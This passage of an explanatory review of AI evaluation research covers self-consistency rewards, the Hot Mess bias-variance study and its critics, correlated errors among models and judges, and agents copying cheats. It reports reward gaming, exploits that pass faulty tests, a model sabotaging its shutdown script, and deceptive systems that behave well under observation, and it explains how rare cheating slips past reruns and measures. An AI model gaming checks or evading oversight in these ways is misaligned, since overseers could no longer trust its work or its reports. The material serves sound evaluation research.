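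Yang and colleagues give less weight to problems on which the model gives very few distinct answers. Combined with a voting method that accounts for the model's confidence, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 52% to 54%, still far below the 79% reached with true answers.

Zhang and colleagues measure how likely the model is to give each candidate answer after each reasoning step, rather than only at the end. Their method favours answers that the model leaned towards early and did not abandon, because correct solutions tended to show this pattern. In their tests, it performed almost as well as training on true answers, and it removes the easy reward for writing 0 after unrelated reasoning. But the reward still comes entirely from the model, so a model that steadily follows the wrong approach from the first line could score well.

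Other remedies bring in outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each solution into a short program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts for extra votes. In the earlier example, 100 answers were split 45 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C. Suppose the programs confirm 5 answers for A, 20 for B and none for C, and each confirmed answer counts for four votes. A then has 40 + 20 = 60 votes and B has 15 + 80 = 95, so training now rewards B, the right answer.

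Across five small models, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points over plain majority voting. The largest gain was on the hardest test, a 2024 competition, where one model rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The gains are modest, perhaps because running a program catches slips in calculation more reliably than misunderstandings. If a solution uses the wrong equation and the program repeats it, the program will confirm the wrong answer.

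Sometimes the outside evidence comes in before or after the vote. Shafayat and colleagues needed true answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, to stop training at the right moment. Majority voting had failed for one model, but Rahman and colleagues got it to work by first training the model on about 43,500 worked solutions. They had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the model had learned from ground truth before the voting began. Training it on the final solutions without the reasoning was not enough.

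### Passing a check after training on it

A tester who finds that a model agrees with itself needs to know whether its developers rewarded it for doing so. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and, before training, 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones pass a test of agreement across repeated attempts. An answer that passes then has a 75% chance of being right, which is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3). If training on agreement raises the pass rates to 100% and 95% while half of the answers are still right, that chance falls to about 51%, which is 1/(1 + 0.95). The model looks far more reliable on the test, but the test is now almost useless for telling which answers to trust.

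A failure still proves that there is an error, so training on a check weakens only the reassurance that comes from passing it.

The same problem arises when a model judges its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training in which the reward depends on how an evaluator answers questions about a solution, such as whether it is correct. In the experiment, the model served as its own evaluator. When training continued long after accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be correct and with repetitions of the answer, which made the evaluator more likely to answer yes. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but the reward could still be gamed.

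Training a model on a few consistency rules may not make it consistent in general. As a simple stand-in for such training, Fluri and colleagues instructed models to work out the opposite question first. This helped GPT-4 only on the negation rule. In the older GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations fell from 52.6% to 37.1% on negation and from 68.6% to 51.0% on Bayes' rule, but rose from 30.8% to 41.3% on rewording. Fluri and colleagues call this only a small bit of evidence, and instructions are a weaker intervention than training, but the results show that a better score on one rule can go with a worse score on another.

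Fluri and colleagues cared about this because developers can train and test on only a limited number of rules. If improvement on some rules reliably carried over to the rest, testers could judge a model's overall consistency from a few. Since it may not, testers need to keep some rules out of training that differ in kind from the ones used in it. The model that answered 0 to everything would have passed a thousand new rewording tests but failed the first time it was asked to add 10.

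## How much of a model's error is the same every time

A model's answer to a question often changes from one run to the next, but training on majority votes teaches the model to repeat its answers, whether they are right or wrong. A tester with an answer key can measure how much of the error repeats. Asking again will expose many mistakes if most of the error varies, but will mostly bring back the same wrong answers if most of it repeats.

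### Splitting error into two parts

Suppose the trip to the hospital takes 20 minutes, and a model says 22 minutes in half of its runs and 28 in the other half. The average answer is 25, which is 5 minutes too long. The square of that gap, 25, is the bias squared. Each answer is also 3 minutes away from the average, and the average square of that distance, 9, is the variance. Together they make 34, which is exactly the average squared error of the individual answers, (2² + 8²)/2. In general,

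error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, in this case 9/34, or about 26%.

We can write each answer to a multiple-choice question as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that picks B gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding up the squared differences between the run's list and the target gives an error of 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

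| What the model does | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among all four | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks A in 90% of runs and B in the rest | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Pure guessing scores only 0.5, because the average of the guesses is far from the target. To score close to 1, a model has to be right most of the time and occasionally wrong. To score a whole set of questions, the tester adds up their variances and divides by the total error.

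### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how advanced AI is likely to fail. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would show bias, because it would produce the same bad outcome each time, while one without any stable aim would show variance, because its bad outcomes would differ. The title comes from a 2023 essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who conjectured that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

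The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The experiments date from the summer of 2025, so all of these models are now far behind the best.

| Task | What counts as correct |
|---|---|
| GPQA, hard science questions with four options | The option in the answer key |
| MMLU, 5,700 general knowledge questions | The option in the answer key |
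| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repairs | The repaired program passes every unit test |
| Questions about shutdown, changes to a model's goals and similar matters | The option labelled as safe |

Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts were usually three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt as well as chance. In the main experiments, the researchers also asked the three commercial models for a probability for each option, which let a model express doubt instead of picking a letter at random.

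Their main figures for multiple-choice questions use a version of the split based on logarithms instead of squares, but they report the same general pattern with both.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with length for every commercial model and task the researchers measured. They sorted the questions by how much a model wrote before answering, or by how many actions an agent took, and divided them into equal groups. On GPQA, the relationship between length and error-incoherence was nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones made fewer mistakes. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run on a question about disconnecting it.

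More frequent failure doesn't by itself raise the share of error that comes from variance. If a single unit test fails in 20% of runs, variance is 80% of the error, but if it fails in 60% of runs, variance is only 40%. For the share to rise on harder tasks, the extra failures have to fall on tests or questions that the model sometimes gets right, or scatter over several wrong answers, rather than pile up on questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. This answers one reader's objection that the result is trivial because harder tasks take longer and produce more mistakes, and mistakes are what the variance measures.

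To separate length from difficulty, the researchers also split the runs on each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the longer half.

A critic pointed out that the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers could come from the questions rather than the models. Short arguments may plausibly lead to only one or two of a question's options, while longer arguments can lead to almost any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers even if length did no harm. The correlation still holds, so a user can treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign, but it is unclear whether cutting the reasoning short would help.

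Another of the study's results suggests that longer reasoning may not in itself make a model's answers more scattered. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models allowed to reason for longer go back and correct themselves more often, but they couldn't confirm this from the transcripts they examined.

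Another reason to expect variation to grow with the length of an agent's task is that small deviations add up over a series of actions unless something corrects them, as Hägele and colleagues note. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) provides some support from 11 families of models. On many tasks, successful runs used a similar sequence of tools, and failing runs drifted away from it gradually rather than through one early mistake. This rests on the assumption that differences between runs of the same task are random. The drift mattered most on tasks that a model completed in some runs and failed in others. On tasks that a model always failed, it tended to take the wrong route each time, and the study treats this as a lack of ability that guidance about the route wouldn't fix.

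An online response to the Hot Mess study proposed that the study's single number combines at least three kinds of failure. An agent may read an important instruction early on and lose track of it thousands of words later. It may never look for a fact that one more command would have revealed. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly, because its training gave it the wrong priorities. To tell these apart, the response suggested first repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If it doesn't, the next test is to prompt the agent to ask for more information before deciding. Failures that persist after both tests are probably due to the agent's priorities.

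Its author predicted that lost instructions cause most of the variation, but hasn't run the test. The three causes also don't correspond exactly to variance and bias. For example, an agent that never checks whether a disk is empty before wiping it will make the same mistake every time, although it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

### Do larger models make more scattered errors?

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. On MMLU, both bias and variance fell as Qwen3 models grew. Variance fell faster than bias on easy questions, so error-incoherence dropped. On the hardest fifth of questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models showed no rise even on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

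In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM accused the paper of selective emphasis. The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the other. One of the researchers replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and pointed to two others in which the trend was clear.

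The first of these was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The survey records what a few people think coherence means, and RobertM reasonably gives it no weight as evidence about AI.

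The second was an artificial task in which small models learned to imitate a program that walks downhill. The landscape was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers recorded 20,000 walks by the program and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. Each trained model then walked on its own from 4,096 starting points. A model's bias was the gap between its average finishing point and the bottom of the bowl, and its variance was the scatter of its finishing points. Both were lower in larger models, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

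Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably. RobertM replies that the small models missed the bottom because they couldn't follow the path, and that this isn't evidence about whether a capable system would want to go somewhere else. The scatter also has a different source than in the other experiments. These models always chose the most likely next symbol, so they would have repeated a walk exactly from the same starting point, and the variation came from the different starting points.

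Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem in the measure itself. When a model answers with a single letter, the logarithmic version of error-incoherence is close to a simple ratio. It is the number of runs that depart from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of runs that miss the correct one. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times:

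| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer in every run | 4 | 1 |
| Questions with occasional slips | 5 (2 runs in 10) | 5 (1 run in 10) |
| Runs that depart from the usual answer | 10 | 5 |
| Runs that miss the correct answer | 50 | 15 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 33% |

The large model slips half as often, but its error-incoherence is higher because it no longer makes most of the repeated errors. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the rising trend on hard questions.

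They therefore reanalyzed the same data with four other measures: the spread of a model's answers, how often two runs disagree, how often a run departs from the usual answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On both GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families.

The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models contradict themselves less often, but variation can still make up a larger share of the few errors that remain. The falling rate of contradictions is the relevant measure for concerns that bigger models will behave more erratically. Deciding how to look for the remaining errors requires knowing the share due to variation, which may be rising on hard questions.

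The choice between logarithms and squares matters more than the similar trends suggest. Graham and colleagues ran invented answers to a three-option question through the original code, which uses logarithms. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125, and one that spread its answers evenly scored 0.940. With squares, the same answers would score about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.50. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model that scores 0.94 is nearly always right or guessing unless they know which version produced the score.

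### Averaging many runs

If errors vary from run to run, combining several runs should cancel some of them. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

The model in the majority-vote example gave the wrong answer A 45% of the time, the right answer B 35% and the wrong answer C 20%. Under squared error, its bias squared is 0.665 and its variance is 0.635, so error-incoherence is 49%. Averaging groups of 32 runs cuts the variance to about 0.02 and error-incoherence to 3%, and nearly halves the total error. But the bias is unchanged, so A still gets the most votes in about 70% of the groups, and would in almost all groups of several hundred runs. A user who sees only the winning answer also misses the disagreement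 between single runs, which would have warned that something was wrong.

An agent usually can't average its actions. It can't combine 32 sent emails into one, or undo the deletion of a database to try again. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect, but they tested only averaging.

### What the word "incoherence" suggests

RobertM objected mainly to the study's use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused and ineffective. By the study's definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, and so is a broken program that always prints the same answer. A system whose errors were tiny but almost entirely due to variance would score as highly incoherent, even if it were extremely good at achieving its goals. RobertM concluded that the measure gives no reason to expect future systems to be harmlessly confused.

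The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" and noted that the measure leaves out how many errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single transcript go together. They also agreed that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and specify throughout that they mean incoherence in errors.

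They still held the larger claim. In reply to the example of a system with tiny errors, one of them argued that variance is the better kind of error to have, because a system whose unwanted goals change from run to run is less likely to pursue any of them across many copies and over a long time. That seems right for a system whose goals do change, but the measure records only that outcomes changed, which can happen for other reasons.

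Graham and colleagues describe two of these reasons. First, a question may be ambiguous, so that different runs answer different readings of it. In earlier research, some models sabotaged a script that would shut them down, which looked like self-preservation, but the resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Second, a model may be indifferent between the options but have to pick one. When researchers made GPT-4o choose whose lives to save, it appeared to prefer some nationalities over others, but once they offered a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

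To rule out both, they wrote 175 short questions that are either high-stakes or have a clear answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into positions, counting two positions as different if no one could sincerely hold both. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an average of about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions received the same position in all 20 runs.

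So current models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, though their positions may still be wrong. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so it doesn't show that these models are consistent on harder questions.

### When the target itself is wrong

Bias depends on what the tester counts as correct. Hägele and colleagues divide it into two parts:

bias = training part + specification part.

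A model's consistent error has a training part, which is the gap between its average behaviour and the objective it was trained on, and a specification part, which is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. Specification gaming belongs to the specification part if the model does it reliably.

The clerk who thinks the bridge is closed marks 50 minutes as the correct time for a trip that really takes 20. Suppose the model's answers average 45 minutes, with a variance of 100. The training part of the bias is 45 − 50 = −5 minutes, the specification part is 50 − 20 = +30, and the total is +25.

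| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured against the clerk's marks | 25 | 100 | 125 | 80% |
| Measured against the real time | 625 | 100 | 725 | 14% |

The error in these answers is mostly scatter when measured against the clerk's marks, but mostly systematic when measured against the real time. If further training teaches the model to say 50 minutes every time, its error against the clerk's marks falls to zero, while its error against the real time rises to 900, all of it bias that comes from the specification.

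The researchers say they don't think their own tasks had meaningful specification errors. But they worry that where the training objective is poor, the specification part would come to make up most of the error, because greater capability should shrink the variance and the training part but not the specification part. The paper is best known for predicting that AI will be a "hot mess", so it is easy to miss that the researchers present their results as a reason to give relatively more attention to reward hacking.

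Their software experiment could not have detected this kind of error, because it counted a repair as correct if it passed the unit tests. An agent that tampered with the tests, or wrote code that handled only the tested cases, would have been scored as having no error of either kind. The safety questions have a different weakness, which is that a model may not do what it says it would do. Multiple-choice science questions are more reliable, since the answer key is usually correct.

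*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) warned policymakers against relying on *The Hot Mess of AI* after the latter was presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Kinne describes a failure that neither half of the split seems to capture, in which a system's outputs stay consistent and keep passing validation while they gradually move away from the truth. Kinne founded a company that develops a method for detecting such drift. The argument goes slightly too far, because a consistent drift away from the truth is simply bias if the tester knows the truth. But in regulated fields such as medicine, an organisation may validate a system once and then assume that it stays reliable. Nobody then has a current target to measure against, so the split can't be calculated.

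### An exploit used in some runs

Even with a perfect target, the measure can mistake deliberate cheating for noise. Imagine an agent that does a task correctly except in a share h of its runs, when it uses one particular exploit. There are two outcomes, so the target is (1, 0) and the average outcome is (1 − h, h). Then

bias² = h² + h² = 2h²

variance = (1 − h) · 2h² + h · 2(1 − h)² = 2h(1 − h)

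and the total error is 2h. Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of 1 − h.

If the agent uses the exploit in 30% of runs, the bias squared is 0.18 and the variance is 0.42, so 70% of the error counts as variance. The exploit is the same every time, and the agent may have chosen it for the same reason every time. With the logarithmic version, the score depends mainly on whether the exploit or the correct outcome is more common:

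| Share of runs with the exploit | Error-incoherence, squares | Error-incoherence, logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | about 100% |
| 30% | 70% | about 100% |
| 70% | 30% | about 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Accidental failures would give similar results to exploits that occurred at the same rate. If an agent failed by accident in 30% of runs and its failures were spread evenly over three different wrong outcomes, variance would make up 80% of its squared error. If every failure had the same wrong outcome, the share would be 70%. Someone has to read what the agent did to tell an exploit from an accident.

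An agent that cheats in every run on 30% of tasks, and never on the others, has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that cheats in 30% of runs on every task has the same total error, but its error-incoherence is 70%. You can't tell the two apart from an overall cheating rate. For example, o3 read a planted solution in 29% of games, which would fit either pattern.

RobertM objected that the study assumes away deceptive AI systems, which behave well while they are being watched and pursue their own aims otherwise. One of the researchers replied that such a system's errors would count as bias, because it would reliably bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the tester can observe the system acting on its aims. But if it misbehaves in only one run in a hundred, nearly all of its error will count as variance, and if it never misbehaves during testing, there will be no error to divide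 into bias and variance.

Rerunning a task helps catch only exploits that are fairly common. If an agent cheats in 30% of runs, five runs have an 83% chance of including at least one exploit. If it cheats in 1%, even 30 runs will miss the exploit about 74% of the time. The tester also has to notice the exploit, and the code, test results and final report within a dishonest run may all agree with each other. In that case the only contradiction is between runs, and a user who asks for the work once can't see it.

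There is some evidence that training on exploits can make a model less consistent. Graham and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on examples of gaming a stated metric instead of doing the work, and it was one of the two least consistent models they tested. On a separate set of 20 short factual questions, each asked 60 times in three framings, it gave contradictory answers to every question.

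This counts against the hypothesis that gaming makes errors coherent. But the training also damaged the model, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 74%, and the model learned by copying written examples rather than by finding exploits that earned a reward. In the same study, models trained on politically slanted economics answers became as consistent as the original model once half of their training examples were ordinary. A model that picks up an exploit during broad training may therefore use it more consistently than one trained on little besides the exploit.

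## Errors that models repeat, and whether a second model notices

Asking a question again exposes an error only if the answer changes. To see how many errors models repeat, Tan and colleagues asked nine open models short science and trivia questions. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They counted an error as repeated only if all 16 of a model's answers to the question meant the same thing.

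Larger models made far fewer errors that changed from one sampled answer to the next, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. So when a larger model gets one of these questions wrong, it is more likely than a smaller one to give the same wrong answer again.

Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suspect common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Larger models may also give the same answer more consistently. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a small model may sometimes answer Canberra and sometimes Sydney. Its larger successor may always answer Canberra, which removes the error, or always answer Sydney, which makes it a repeated one.

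The definition is strict, since an error counts as changing unless 15 further draws all match it. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance of 15 matches is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so more than half of such errors would count as changing. A user who asked two or three times would probably get the same answer each time.

These results seem to conflict with the Hot Mess study, in which errors varied more on tasks that needed longer reasoning. But the tasks differed. A short factual question mostly tests whether the model remembers something, while a long calculation or software repair gives separate runs many chances to diverge. The Hot Mess study also found that the errors of larger Qwen models varied less on easy general knowledge questions. Errors are therefore likely to repeat mainly when a model is recalling facts, and to vary more in long pieces of work.

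### Why semantic entropy misses repeated errors

Many methods for detecting errors treat disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of doubt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed one of the best known. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney" form one group.
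3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

If five of ten answers say Canberra, three say Sydney and two say Melbourne, the entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 1.03 with natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if all ten say Canberra, and also if all ten say Sydney. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for arbitrary wrong answers, which they present as only some of the false statements that models make.

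Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and three other methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Changing errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
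| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing at detecting repeated errors, because correct answers sometimes vary a little. Suppose every repeated error has an entropy of 0, as do 80% of the correct answers, and the other 20% have higher entropy. A wrong answer then never has higher entropy than a correct one. The two tie in 80% of pairs, and each tie counts as half, so the method scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

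Most of this drop follows from how the researchers chose the errors. They labelled an error as repeated when its samples agreed, so a method that looks for disagreement had almost nothing to find. The other rows are more informative because their methods don't compare samples. Those methods also do worse on repeated errors, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer tends to show few other signs of uncertainty.

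The probe, a small network that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the model's internal activity, is the most reliable. It needs examples that somebody has already marked, so it relies on outside evidence during training, though not when it judges a new answer.

### When a model approves its own work

Another common check is to have a model review its own output. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others agreed that their output met the specification they had worked from. They ran 12 tests covering 491 concepts and adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

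The researchers then compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes confirmed by physicians. Models that agreed more with themselves also reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, a 0.1 increase in the agreement score was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

This pattern appears only across models. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes on that concept. The evidence is therefore only a comparison of ten models, which may differ in many other ways.

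Much of the association also depends on one test of whether a model will write and then endorse an answer based on incomplete reasoning. The physicians had found a similar fault in advice about how urgently patients needed care. The models' advice was broadly right but left out warnings or the signs that should send someone to hospital. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to approve answers. Perhaps the models that make more mistakes are the lenient reviewers, rather than the consistent ones. Either way, a model's approval of its own work is poor evidence that the work is right.

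### Rerunning the model's method on a changed question

A more demanding test is whether the model's written reasoning predicts its answer to a different question. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) ran this test on 1,319 school mathematics problems with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 that solved only 28% of them.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns $18 a day, but the model multiplied the 16 eggs by the three she ate, subtracted three and then four, and doubled the result to get $82. Each calculation is correct, so checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal the mistake. About two thirds of the model's wrong solutions contained no false equation.

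Hegde's test turns the model's working into a short program, changes one number in the problem and runs the program again. When the price changes from $2 to $5, the program gives $205, but the model's direct answer to the changed problem was $450. The mismatch is evidence against the original solution, and the tester can find it without knowing that the correct answer to the changed problem is $45.

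The test could be applied to 847 solutions:

| | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Method predicted the new answer | 146 | 95 |
| Method did not predict it | 122 | 484 |

Of the solutions that passed, 61% were correct, compared with 32% of all solutions. But 95 of the 579 wrong solutions (16.4%) passed, and 122 of the 268 correct ones failed, many of them because the model got the changed problem wrong.

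A wrong solution passes when the model makes the same mistake both times. If it had multiplied the eggs by the number eaten in the changed problem too, it would have answered $205 and passed. The test missed 22% of solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, the highest miss rate for any type of error. A stronger model should produce fewer false alarms, but Hegde warns that a model with more systematic errors would also give the test less to detect. The 16.4% comes from one weak model, so it can't be used as an estimate for current ones.

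Finding a wrong answer doesn't help much if the same model then has to correct it. In a separate experiment, a detector that read the written working flagged 540 solutions, 473 wrong and 67 correct. The model tried all of them again with a hint about the kind of mistake. It corrected 58 of the wrong solutions but got 50 of the correct ones wrong, for a net gain of eight.

Hegde gives a rule for when such retries improve accuracy. If retrying fixes a share R of the wrong answers and spoils a share D of the right ones, the proportion of flagged answers that are wrong must exceed D/(R + D). Here R was 12.3% and D was 74.6%, so retries would help only if more than about 86% of the flagged answers were wrong, and 87.6% were.

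### What another model can add

A different model may not share the first model's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer.

They used this to improve the probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and another probe reads the second model's internal activity. The final score is

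(1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the second model),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose on a separate set of questions. On repeated errors, the average score rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes trained and worked on the same collection of questions. When they worked on a different collection, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

Some of this improvement comes from using a larger model rather than from adding a second one. For answers by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the original probe scored 0.825, and a probe of Llama 3.1-70B scored 0.874 without access to the Qwen model's internal activity. The larger model may have learned more of the answers. But Llama 3.2-3B, which is smaller than the Qwen model, also helped. Its probe alone scored 0.813, slightly below the original, and combining the two probes gave 0.845, so each must have detected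 some errors that the other missed.

The result for the larger Llama model is useful to outsiders, who usually can't see inside a commercial model. They could feed the commercial model's answers to an open model and probe the open model instead. They would still need labeled examples to train the probe, and Tan and colleagues tested only short factual answers.

### Capable models increasingly err alike

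The low overlap of 9.6% seems hard to reconcile with the findings of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%.

The two figures have different denominators. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model repeated an error, including those the second model got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If the second model were wrong on 16% of the first model's repeated errors and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the two models would share 9.6% of the repeated errors (0.16 × 0.6). A second model helps mostly by answering correctly where the first is wrong,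 and much less by giving a different wrong answer.

An example shows how much shared errors matter. Two models answer 1,000 questions. The first gets 800 right, and the second also gets 720 of those right. Of the 200 the first gets wrong, the second gets 100 right and 100 wrong.

| Same answer when both are wrong | First model's errors exposed by disagreement | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
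|---|---|---|
| 33% | 167 of 200 | 4.4% |
| 60% | 140 of 200 | 7.7% |
| 97% | 103 of 200 | 11.9% |

The last row is plausible. Kim and colleagues found 97% agreement between two closely related Llama models. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

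Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 0.3%. Their expected agreement is therefore about 81.3%. If they agree on 88%, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The full version of this measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

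Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Some of the agreement may also come from the tests. Question writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so two models can pick the same wrong one without having much else in common. When an answer key is wrong, accurate models that give the right answer will all appear to make the same mistake. Neither possibility explains why related models share more errors than unrelated ones, but both could exaggerate the trend among the most accurate models.

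Shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, the grader overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models by rejecting right answers to questions it had got wrong. A developer who trained a stronger model on these marks would reward it for copying the grader's mistakes.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in judges that marked free-text answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, the marks a model received correlated strongly with its similarity to the judge (0.84 on average). The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for each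 model's accuracy.

Earlier studies found that judges favour their own output, and some public rankings try to avoid this by leaving out the model that does the judging. The results of Goel and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough, because a judge also favours other models that make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues likewise found that some judges gave especially generous scores to models from their own company.

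### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also share errors because they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Writing code to pass the faulty test was cheating, and the instructions forbade it.

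When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether the tests had accepted or rejected each one. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison alone could mislead, since some problems may make every agent more likely to cheat, so Vaid also planted cheats in the file. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for one model, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

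The label may make cheating look permitted, which would explain why agents copied the same cheat less often when the file called it rejected. The cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, which may be why many copied it even then.

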